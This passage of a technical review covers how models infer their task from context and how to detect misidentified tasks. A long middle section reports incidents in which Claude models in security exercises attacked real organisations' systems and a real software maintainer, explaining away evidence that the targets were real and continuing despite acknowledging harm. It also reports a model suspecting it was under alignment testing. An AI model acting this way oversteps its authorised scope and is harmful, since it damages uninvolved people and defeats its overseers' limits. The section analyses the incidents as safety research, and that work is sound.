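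When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the example texts, leaving no rule to learn, removing the learning heads hardly affected performance, but removing the recognition heads still reduced it severely. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", removing the recognition heads had much less effect. Recognition heads also attend more to the labels in the examples, while learning heads attend more to the new question.

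"Recognition" here covers only the set of labels, a narrower meaning than in the work of Pan and colleagues. The ordinary and swapped review tasks share the labels "positive" and "negative", so recognition heads would point to both words in either task. The model's choice between them would depend more on the learning heads, so the model could misidentify the swapped task even if every recognition head worked perfectly.

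Liu's study of the animal prompts shows that replacing the outputs of a few attention layers can be enough to change a model's answer. Liu replaced the attention outputs of three of the 16 layers in the small model Pythia-1B with those from a matching prompt whose labels were not all "cat". This raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, almost the 0.443 that the matching prompt produced.

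Liu also argues that a similar model, Llama-3.2-1B, identifies the right animal in its middle layers and then overrides it. Reading the model's preferred answer from those layers gave "dog" nearly every time, even when all the examples said "cat". But all the test descriptions were of dogs, so a layer that always favoured "dog" would have scored just as well.

### Competition during pretraining

Recognition and learning may also interfere with each other as a model develops. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tested saved versions of several models from 17 points in their pretraining. They used random labels to measure recognition and abstract labels to measure learning. They counted an interval as competitive if one ability rose and the other fell, each by more than one percentage point. They measured the intensity of the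 competition as the fall divided by the rise, so a fall of 2 points alongside a rise of 4 would count as 0.5.

All the models had competitive intervals, and in some models these made up more than half of all intervals. Models with a higher average intensity of competition tended to be worse at in-context learning by the end of pretraining (correlation −0.591), though MiniCPM-2B and CrystalCoder-7B were exceptions. Among models with the same training setup, larger ones generally showed less intense competition, perhaps because they have room to develop both abilities separately.

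This is only weak evidence that one ability suppresses the other. Two unrelated scores that fluctuate at random would move in opposite directions about half the time, and a correlation across so few models could easily be due to chance. In-context learning also improved during 78% of the competitive intervals for MiniCPM-2B and 57% for Amber-7B, so competition did not usually coincide with a decline.

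### Descriptions that may be wrong

Most prompts also describe the task in words, and the description may be out of date or meant for another task. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, treat a description as a prior over tasks with two properties. Its *specificity* is how little uncertainty it leaves about the task if it is *relevant*, meaning that it is about the right task. Its *reliability*, $p$, is the probability that it is relevant. The prior over tasks is then

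$$p\,Q_{\text{desc}} + (1-p)\,Q_0$$

where $Q_{\text{desc}}$ is the distribution of tasks if the description is relevant, and $Q_0$ is the distribution without any description.

On the slot machine, the description could be a sign with the words "Type L". Suppose the sign is relevant nine times in ten, and otherwise someone put it there without checking, so the machine is equally likely to be L or R. If lever 1 then keeps missing, the sign should lose credibility:

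| Misses in a row on lever 1 | Probability that the sign is relevant | Probability of L | Probability of L if the sign's relevance stays at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 78% | 83% | 92% |
| 2 | 51% | 54% | 91% |
| 3 | 22% | 23% | 90% |

A player who updates correctly changes levers after three misses, but one who never reconsiders the sign keeps pulling lever 1 no matter how often it misses.

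Nguyen and colleagues measure a description's value as the number of extra examples that would reduce the error by the same amount. They work this out for a problem in which the task is a list of $d$ unknown coefficients. With no examples, the ideal predictor's expected squared error is

$$\big[(1-p^2)\,\tau_0^2 + p^2\,\tau^2\big]\,d$$

where $\tau_0^2$ is the variance of each coefficient without a description and $\tau^2$ is its variance given a relevant one. Specificity is $1/\tau^2$. Even a perfectly specific description, with $\tau = 0$, leaves the first term, because without examples nothing reveals whether the description is relevant.

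Reliability therefore limits how much specificity can help. With five coefficients and $\tau_0^2 = 10$, a fully reliable description with a specificity of 100 is worth about 106 examples. At 90% reliability, it is worth only 4.7, barely more than the 4.1 for a description with a specificity of 1. But the more specific description's value rises to 83.5 after 100 examples, because the examples help show whether it is relevant.

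Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers on this problem. The models came close to the ideal when descriptions were as reliable in testing as in training. They learned how much to rely on descriptions from how often descriptions were relevant in training. Models trained at 90% reliability still underused descriptions when every test description was relevant, and got only 60% of the ideal value from them.

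Pretrained language models had a simpler problem, which was to estimate the average of a source of random numbers from one, two or four examples. The description gave a value for this average with a standard deviation of 10. The prompt also included a warning that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the average was equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 999. The table gives the description's value in examples, both when the model reasoned before answering and when it didn't:

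| Predictor | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Predictor that never revises the 90% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.2 | not tested |

Most of the ideal predictor's advantage comes from detecting when the examples contradict the description. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched the ideal predictor almost exactly with reasoning, but without it they did little better than the predictor that never revises the 90%. They also made too little use of a specific description when the prompt had no warning, so judging relevance wasn't their only difficulty.

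Nguyen and colleagues also tested descriptions in words. The models had to sort messages into two folders by one of 60 possible rules, using a note that had a 50% chance of being wrong. An ideal predictor revises that 50% as it sees examples. On messages where revising it made a difference, 90% of Haiku 5.5's predictions after two examples, and 99% after four, were closer to the ideal predictor's than to those of a predictor that doesn't revise it. For GPT-6 Sol after four examples, the share was 87% with reasoning and 45% without.

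In both experiments, the prompt specified what to expect if the description was wrong. When the researchers instead said only that the average was "unknown" in that case, even models that reasoned updated much less. The researchers measured how closely the weight a model gave the description followed the probability that the description was relevant, with 1 as the ideal. At 50% reliability, the vaguer prompt lowered this figure from 0.96 to 0.01 for GPT-6 Sol and from 0.99 to 0.30 for Opus 4.6. That prompt has no single correct answer, but any reasonable assumption about the unknown average would call for some updating. Nguyen and colleagues note that real instructions rarely state how likely they are to be about the right task. They recommend giving examples alongside any instruction that may be wrong, so that the model can check the instruction against the examples.

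## A 2026 case: Claude models that treated the real internet as part of an exercise

In 2026, four Claude language models entered systems belonging to real organisations during security exercises. Anthropic, which develops Claude, uses such exercises to measure how well its models can break into computer systems. Each model received a fictional scenario and had to find a piece of secret information, the "flag", on a target machine. Each model read in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a mistake in the set-up.

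Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case that bears on how a system infers its task from context, though it does not describe the case as meta-learning. Each model's weights were fixed, so it had to work out from its context what kind of setting it was in. The right behaviour depended on the setting, because the task was to attack machines built for the exercise, not machines belonging to strangers. The context contained one false statement and growing evidence against it.

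| Model | What it took the real systems to be | What it did when signs of reality appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | Explained them away and carried on |
| An internal research model | Parts of a complete replica of the internet | Stopped after recognising a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Carried on |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | Briefly wondered if they were unrelated, then carried on |

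The Opus 4.7 incident covers four runs, and each of the others covers one. Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 incident later and has studied it less. When that model could no longer reach its target, it tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault kept the command from working, and it tried seven more times.

### From a false belief to biased reasoning

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) covered the first three models in the table and attributed their behaviour to a false belief. The models had been told they were offline, so they assumed that whatever they reached was part of the exercise. Such exercises often include realistic details, so realism was not clear evidence that a target lay outside the exercise. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, in which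 a model does not act as its developers intend. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

In its harsher September assessment, Anthropic attributed the behaviour to *biased reasoning*, which is reading the evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and to *recklessness*, which is pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also said that its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, because its only evidence was what the models said they believed.

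The two accounts lead to different predictions. If a false belief caused the attacks, correcting it should stop them. Anthropic tested this by *resampling*. Researchers cut the record of a run at a chosen point, edited what the model had seen or written, and let the model continue many times. Another model then classified each continuation.

The replays suggest that each model made a different error. The research model misidentified its setting. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real but was wrong about having permission. Mythos 5 described its setting as simulated, but its actions hardly changed when evidence led it to describe the setting differently.

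### The same evidence with and without its context

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. Researchers showed each tool output from the incident, without the rest of the record, to separate instances of the model. These instances judged that 79% of the outputs were probably from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated the output as real in only three cases, or 1% of its actions. For 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and for the remaining 27% it didn't address whether the output was real.

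This gap doesn't prove bias on its own. The separate instances had not been told that there was no internet access, so they started from a different prior. Even a perfect Bayesian who trusted the prompt would judge many outputs differently in context. The comparison is also between answers to a direct question and remarks the model made unprompted.

However, a model should trust the prompt less as evidence against it accumulates. Suppose that, given the prompt, the chance that the connection is real is only one in 1,000, and each output is twice as likely on the real internet as in an exercise. If the outputs are independent, ten of them bring the odds to about even, and twenty bring them to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a real connection. The Mythos 5 run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. A model that still called everything simulated was behaving more as if it never reconsidered what the prompt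 had told it.

Someone who believes in the simulation can avoid this arithmetic by assuming that the exercise copies the internet perfectly. Every output is then equally likely in either setting, so no output changes the odds. The research model settled on a theory of this kind. Such a theory should start with a very low prior, though, because copying the whole internet for one exercise would be an enormous undertaking.

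Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, even as the evidence of a real internet grew. Researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model about this. It acknowledged the possibility about 88% of the time soon after it committed to its harmful plan, about 15% of the time by action 250, and almost never when it carried the plan out. Late in the run, the software replaced the older part of the context with a summary, and the figure jumped back up to about 40%, although nothing about the outside world had changed.

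Some of the evidence Mythos 5 relied on was weak. According to the July account, it treated the systems' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the environment. The date was correct, but it probably seemed wrong because most of the model's training text came from earlier years.

Anthropic also suggests a broader influence. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are uncertain. In the terms used for smaller systems, this would be a prior learned from the training family. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying, correctly, that the website or application was simulated. The rate fell during training, which suggests that training didn't consistently reward the habit. Anthropic found no single root cause.

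### When a stated belief does not govern action

The next experiment added signs of reality, signs of a simulation or nothing to the record, and measured what Mythos 5 wrote and did. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, signs of reality raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went on to act outside the exercise in about 45% of replays in all three conditions. When replays started earlier, while it was only exploring, it went on to act outside the exercise in about 74% to 89% of them, and the added evidence again had no significant effect.

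There could be an innocent explanation. As with the slot machine, a large change in belief need not change the best action. Mythos 5 also raised the possibility in 88% of replays, which isn't the same as giving it an 88% probability. Its belief might have changed, but not enough to make it stop.

When the possible harm is serious, though, that point should be low. Suppose continuing gains 1 if the target is simulated and loses 20 if it is real, while stopping gains nothing. Continuing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a real target is below 1 in 21, or just under 5%. A model that stops only when it is nearly certain the target is real is using a much higher threshold, and it is fair to call that reckless.

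Mythos 5's stated probabilities were also unstable. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less, although it had learned nothing new about the target. Across all cases where it acknowledged some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to complete certainty 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that its answer was a private note (27% compared with 13%). Anthropic doesn't consider that effect large, but whether an answer is private is no evidence of whether a network is real.

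Mythos 5 changed its behaviour only when information about its setting was unambiguous. When researchers added a line saying that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued with its original plan. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

### When the conclusion governs action but the evidence hardly matters

The internal research model behaved in almost the opposite way. After its target machine shut down partway through the exercise, the model reasoned at length about whether the internet it could now reach was real. It ran tests, and although many of them pointed to a real internet, it concluded that it was in a replica. When researchers replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. Separate instances judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to a real system, while the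 model had read only 31% of it that way during the run.

Researchers then replayed the moment at which the model had recognised a real company and stopped. They counted how often it *de-escalated*, or backed away from the attack, within ten actions:

| Change to the record | Replays in which the model de-escalated |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Signs of a fictitious company in place of the real one | 0% |
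| A neutral statement added to its reasoning | 14% |
| A statement in its reasoning that the setting is simulated | 0% |
| A statement in its reasoning that the setting is real | 100% |

The evidence of a real company made only a small difference, whereas the conclusion inserted into the model's reasoning determined the outcome. With Mythos 5, evidence changed what the model wrote about what was real, but those statements didn't change what it did. The two cases aren't quite comparable, because the inserted conclusion was a flat assertion, while Mythos 5 hedged much of what it wrote about reality. Mythos 5 also abandoned its plan when someone told it flatly that the machine was real.

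The 5.5% figure also means that the model's decision to stop, one of the hopeful points in the July account, may have been luck. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is more likely.

Pressure to finish the task seems to have contributed. When researchers gave the model a command for ending a broken exercise and promised no penalty for using it, the model used it every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. In another test, where researchers showed the model only unambiguous signs of a real internet, it left the real systems alone in every replay but always looked for simulated targets instead of giving up.

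### When the target is known to be real

Opus 4.7 made no comparable mistake about its setting. The fictional company in its exercise had nearly the same name as a real one, whose website the model came across after failing to find the flag. When researchers asked, it said 89% of the time that this was a real operating company and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. It seems to have reasoned that a site with the right name, reachable from the exercise network, must be part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company, during an exercise in which they had mistakenly been given internet access.

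More evidence that the company was real would be no help with this error, and the replays bear that out:

| Change to the record | Replays with any action against the real site | Replays that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner stating that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

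In its reasoning, Opus 4.7 questioned unprompted who owned the site or whether it had authorisation in only 1.5% of replays. But when researchers followed a claim of authorisation by asking who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. It could reach the right conclusion from what it already knew, but it rarely did so without being asked.

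The early Opus 4.6 model seems to have made a similar error. It never called its environment simulated, but it treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages. When asked, it always said it had authorisation.

### A reminder that fades within three turns

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 kept going mainly because it had already started. Researchers inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how far back in the record it stood:

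| Model turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. It resembles the way an imitator can mistake its own actions for evidence about the task, because the model may take a record full of attacks as a sign that the exercise calls for attacking. But the figures would also fit a model that gives more weight to recent text. Moving the reminder back changes both its distance and how much of the model's own work follows it. Inserting three turns of unrelated text instead would help separate the two explanations.

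Reports of a later Anthropic study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), also describe momentum. The study concerns another incident, in July, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. According to the study, the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. Mythos 5 nevertheless took actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it targeted the maintainer of a real software project. A misconfigured connection can't explain the AISI incident, so the false statement about internet access is less likely to fully explain the others.

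According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), an explicit warning of harm to real people, placed in the model's notes before the attack began, cut the share of replays in which it attacked from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that three other models attacked in 0–13% of replays of the same kind, far below the starting figure of 83%.

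### AISI's version of the test

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's own experiments on the incident. AISI edited the summary of earlier work that the model received just before it acted against the maintainer. Each edit suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then either let the model continue, with simulated responses, or asked it directly about harm and scope.

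After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it attacked in every replay even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 replays. As in Anthropic's experiments, an explicit prohibition worked much better than facts that implied one.

The AISI team also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated. The model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. In the slot machine calculation, this evidence would multiply the odds by 1, leaving them unchanged. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer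 was simulated. If the errors were random, some should have favoured the opposite conclusion.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked when they said that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, still showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

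### Newer models and the limits of the evidence

Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But in single-turn replays of the research model's incident, Opus 5 held back less often than the original model had.

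Part of the improvement may come from training models to accept failure. Anthropic has training environments in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model is rewarded only if it gives up without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic left early versions out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these environments averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. A model that has rarely been given an impossible task may act as if there must be a way to get the flag, and look for one further and further outside the exercise.

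The rates for newer models are hard to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm only when they said the environment was fake, and in these tests they were right. The program running the tests was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, because Mythos 5 said the same thing about real people. They also suspect that the newer Opus 5.5, which never attacked in their replays, may have improved partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

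The replays also have weaknesses. They begin partway through a run, so some of the later misbehaviour may continue what was already in the record. Edited evidence and simulated responses can't perfectly reproduce the original exercise. Models did most of the classifying, and Anthropic's researchers could check only some of it by hand. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in differences between conditions, such as 0% against 100%, than in any single rate, such as the 5.5%.

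Researchers also looked for unstated doubts in Mythos 5's internal activity, using a tool that turns the activity into written explanations. Of 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, 44 showed a signal that the environment was real. But the tool can invent explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. The behavioural experiments show which changes to the model's context altered its actions, but they don't settle what it believed either.

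Anthropic was also assessing its own models, after first publishing a more favourable account. AISI's study supports the finding that statements and actions did not match, but AISI worked closely with Anthropic and was investigating an incident in its own tests. An outside review should come from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. On November 5, 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. METR does not appear to have published any findings from the investigation by that date.

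## Detecting that the task has been misidentified

A system can assign high probability to a wrong task when the true one is missing from its training family, so high confidence is weak evidence that its estimate is right. A better check is whether the favoured task predicts the data as well as it would if it were the true one.

Take the machine that pays 60% of the time on lever 1 and 90% on lever 2. Three payouts on lever 1 are enough to make the system 98.5% sure of L. On a real L machine, a system sure of L would have an average log-loss per pull of

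$$-0.8\ln 0.8 \;-\; 0.2\ln 0.2 \;\approx\; 0.500$$

On this machine, the average is $-0.6\ln 0.8 - 0.4\ln 0.2$, or 0.778. The loss varies a lot from pull to pull, with a standard deviation of 0.555 on an L machine, so a few bad results are weak evidence. Over $k$ pulls, the standard error of the average is $0.555/\sqrt{k}$, so the excess reaches three standard errors after about 36 pulls.

Suppose those 36 pulls give 21 payouts and 15 misses. The odds of L over R are then $4^6$, or 4,096 to 1. But L still explains the results poorly, because an L machine would produce 15 or more misses only about once in 400 times.

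An alarm set at two standard errors would go off after about 16 pulls, but it would also go off on 2.7% of real L machines. Both false-alarm rates assume that the system checks only once, at a time fixed in advance. A system that checks after every pull has more chances to raise a false alarm, and if it plays long enough, it will eventually raise one at any fixed number of standard errors.

A test that looks only for excess loss can also miss a misidentified task. Suppose a player who is sure of R pulls lever 2, which pays 90% of the time instead of the expected 80%. The average log-loss is 0.362, which is lower than expected, so the test will almost never detect the error. A test for deviations in either direction needs about 144 pulls to reach three standard errors.

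### A mistake that leaves no trace

Now suppose lever 1 pays 80% of the time and lever 2 pays 90%. A player who is sure of L pulls only lever 1, which pays exactly as often as L predicts. Every possible record of these pulls is as probable as it would be on an L machine, so the player can't tell the two machines apart from the record, however long it is. The player keeps earning an average of 0.1 fewer coins per pull than lever 2 would pay.

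Only pulling lever 2 can reveal the mistake. On an L machine, it pays 20% of the time, so three payouts in a row would have a probability of 0.8%. But if the machine really is L, those three test pulls cost 1.8 coins on average. A detector that only watches can show that the data contradict the estimate, but it can't rule out a mistake about untried actions.

### Comparing real data with imagined data

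For a large network, nobody can work out the expected loss by hand. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024), in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, use the model's own imagined data as the standard. Their test needs some labelled examples in the context and others held out:

1. The model generates extra examples one at a time, adding each to its context. The longer context stands for one particular task that the model considers possible.
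2. Using that context, the model generates a new imagined dataset.
3. The program computes the log-loss of the imagined dataset and of the real held-out examples, both given the longer context.
4. After many rounds, the *p-value* is the share of rounds in which the imagined data had at least as high a loss as the real data. A value below a chosen threshold, such as 5%, raises an alarm.

For the record with 15 misses, the p-value would be about 0.25%, because about one in 400 imagined runs on an L machine would have that many misses.

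Jesson and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 7B with four language datasets. The model did well on two, labelling film reviews and sorting news by topic. It did little better than guessing on the other two, judging whether medical questions have the same meaning and whether one sentence follows from another. At every threshold from 1% to 50%, the p-value separated the two groups better than chance. A version without the first step, which needs less computation, gave fewer false alarms but missed more of the tasks the model couldn't do.

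Four datasets are weak evidence. The language test also used only 20 rounds, so thresholds of 1% and 5% are identical, because both require that none of the 20 imagined datasets had as high a loss as the real one. An alarm also doesn't prove that the task was misidentified, because the model might recognise the medical task perfectly well but lack the knowledge to do it.

The test works poorly when a model's predictions are vague, because the expected loss is already high and bad results don't look unusual. In an example from Jesson and colleagues, a model trained on curves made needlessly wide predictions for straight-line data, while one trained on straight lines made narrow, wrong predictions for curves. The test is better suited to detecting narrow, wrong predictions.

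An agent trained on recordings may also encounter results that its encoder never learned to interpret. If the recordings contain only experts' successes, a failed attempt will be unlike any of them, even though it is useful evidence about the task. *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes IDAQ, which scores each episode the agent collects and excludes unfamiliar ones from the task estimate. A score based on the episode's total reward worked well. But IDAQ sets its threshold using an initial batch of episodes from the new task, so if the task is unlike anything in training, the episodes with the best scores may still pass.

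### Distance from familiar task estimates

Another approach is to check whether the task estimate looks like those from training. The best-studied tests of this kind come from *amortized Bayesian inference*, in which scientists train a network on simulated data to infer the settings of a simulator. The simulator's possible settings are the family of training tasks, and a *simulation gap* arises when real data come from a process the simulator doesn't reproduce. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) warns that under such a gap, the network's answer may not match any coherent Bayesian update, so it may be worse than choosing the closest task in that family.

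Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, add a test for these gaps. A *summary network* compresses each dataset into a short list of numbers, from which a second network infers the settings. Training pushes the summaries of simulated datasets towards a standard bell curve. The score is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between simulated and real summaries:

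$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\kappa(z, z')] \;+\; \mathbb{E}[\kappa(w, w')] \;-\; 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(z, w)]$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are summaries of simulated datasets, $w$ and $w'$ are summaries of real ones, and $\kappa$ measures similarity, with larger values for summaries closer together. If the simulated and real summaries have the same distribution, the score is zero. To set the threshold, the program repeatedly recomputes the score with simulated datasets in place of the real ones and picks the value that only 5% of these scores exceed.

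One experiment used a simulator of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany. Schmitt and colleagues generated test data from three versions of the simulator, each with one part missing. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected the gap this often:

| Part missing from the process behind the data | One time series | Two time series | Five time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | About 100% |
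| The way cases are observed | 78.9% | 80.4% | About 100% |
| A "carrier" stage of infection | 63.1% | 69.0% | About 100% |

The real German record passed the test, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that their simulator was well specified for that period. That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because the test fails to detect a missing carrier stage 37% of the time when it has only one series, as it did here.

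A summary of the data that is good enough to identify the task may not reveal that no task fits. In one experiment, a network had to infer two averages from 100 noisy points. When it compressed the data into two numbers, which are enough to infer the averages, the test for whether any task fit missed changes in the amount of noise. With four numbers, the test detected these changes, but the changes also made the inferred averages less accurate.

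In the slot machine example, the net count (payouts minus misses) is enough to tell L from R. It is 6 for the record of 21 payouts and 15 misses, but also for 8 payouts and 2 misses, which is an ordinary start on an L machine. A detector that uses only the net count can't distinguish these records, so it also needs the number of pulls.

Distance is also only a rough guide to how much error a change causes. Schmitt and colleagues trained a network to infer the handwriting style of the digits 0 to 4. In the version that also received the digit's label, familiar images had an MMD of 0.026 and an error of 0.124. Unusually extreme styles had an MMD of 0.165 and an error of 0.896, while images of the digit 9 had an MMD of 2.470 and an error of 0.693. Both changes stood out from the familiar images, but the digit 9 produced a smaller error than the extreme styles despite its much larger MMD.

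Schmitt and colleagues prefer to test the summaries because posteriors can look legitimate even when they are wrong. They raise the same objection to checks that compare real data with the model's predictions, since those predictions depend on the same posterior. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) adds that when such a check fails, the cause may be either a wrong model or poor inference. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) suggests checking, before training any inference network, whether the real data fall within the range of the simulated data.

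Distances can also fail when the training family contains several kinds of task. If the estimates for training tasks cluster around 1 and 3, an unfamiliar task at 2 is closer to the overall average than any familiar one. *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning* (Park, Almecija and colleagues, 2022) introduces LUMA, which models each cluster separately. LUMA's score is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole context under the learned training family, so a high score means the family as a whole explains the context badly.

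The experiment tested whether the scores could pick out unfamiliar kinds of curve after meta-learners were trained either on sine waves alone or on sine waves and straight lines. The table gives the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar task gets a higher score than a familiar one. This probability is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Method | Trained on sine waves, 5 examples | 10 examples | Trained on sine waves and lines, 5 examples | 10 examples |
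|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMA | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| CNP (an encoder) | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| TNP-D (a transformer) | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.522 | 0.534 |
| PLATIPUS (sampled versions of MAML) | 0.820 | 0.944 | 0.668 | 0.836 |
| BaMAML (sampled versions of MAML) | 0.671 | 0.847 | 0.528 | 0.579 |

CNP and TNP-D had almost perfect AUCs when trained on one kind of task, but did no better than guessing when trained on two. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to encoders that compress every context into a single representation. The curves in these tests are very simple, though, and an AUC doesn't give the false-alarm rate at whatever threshold an engineer would have to choose.

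### Disagreement between models

Models trained separately on the same tasks often agree on familiar data and disagree on unfamiliar data. To check task estimates this way, engineers could train several encoders from different random starting weights and give them all the same context. Each encoder may arrange its task vectors differently, so engineers would have to measure disagreement between the predictions made from those vectors. They would set the threshold for flagging an estimate based on the amount of disagreement on familiar tasks.

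This approach fails when all the models make the same mistake. Five encoders that had all learned Bayes' rule perfectly would assign L the same probability after seeing the same pulls of lever 1 on the 60% and 90% machine. Their outputs would differ only where training had not determined the answer. A second model is more useful if it hasn't read the same misleading context, as with the separate instances that judged Mythos 5's evidence.

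Few studies have tested groups of task encoders directly. PLATIPUS and BaMAML are similar in that they estimate uncertainty by sampling several adapted versions of a model, but neither was reliable with two kinds of training task. Most other work on disagreement concerns ordinary classifiers, each trained for one task.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to *prior-fitted networks*, in-context learners trained on millions of synthetic datasets. Two such networks for tables, TabPFN and TabICL, read labelled rows as context and predict the labels of new rows. *TabPFN* (2025) cautions that strong benchmark results don't show that the synthetic training data cover practical settings in general.

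The detector, called CALD, forces one network to disagree with itself:

1. It takes a batch of 128 new rows without labels, and a set of labelled "anchor" rows from the familiar source.
2. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to label the anchor rows correctly while contradicting its own original predictions on the new rows.
3. It records the final loss on the anchor rows. If the new rows resemble them, the two aims conflict and the loss stays high. If the new rows are unfamiliar, the network can change its answers there without disturbing the anchor rows, so the loss falls.
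4. It raises an alarm if the loss is lower than in 95% of the runs with familiar rows in place of the new ones.

With 50 such runs, the false-alarm rate on familiar data is provably at most $0.05 + 1/51$, or about 7%, if the settings are fixed in advance. In the main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate using data they knew to be shifted, so the limit doesn't cover those results, although a fixed learning rate gave similar detection on average.

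They tested 14 shifts, such as new hospitals or different groups of people, and called a shift harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. Averaging their figures over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts gives these rates:

| Detector | Harmful shifts detected | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Drop in the network's confidence | 95% | 55% |
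| Distance to the nearest familiar rows | 86% | 86% |
| GradOrth (based on gradients) | 76% | 36% |

The distance score raised an alarm at almost any change. On one dataset about adults' incomes, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 rival methods raised an alarm essentially every time, while CALD raised none. Such an alarm correctly shows that the data have changed, but it is no use as a warning of errors. CALD also had failures, including alarms on at least 98% of batches from a harmless shift in bank-marketing data.

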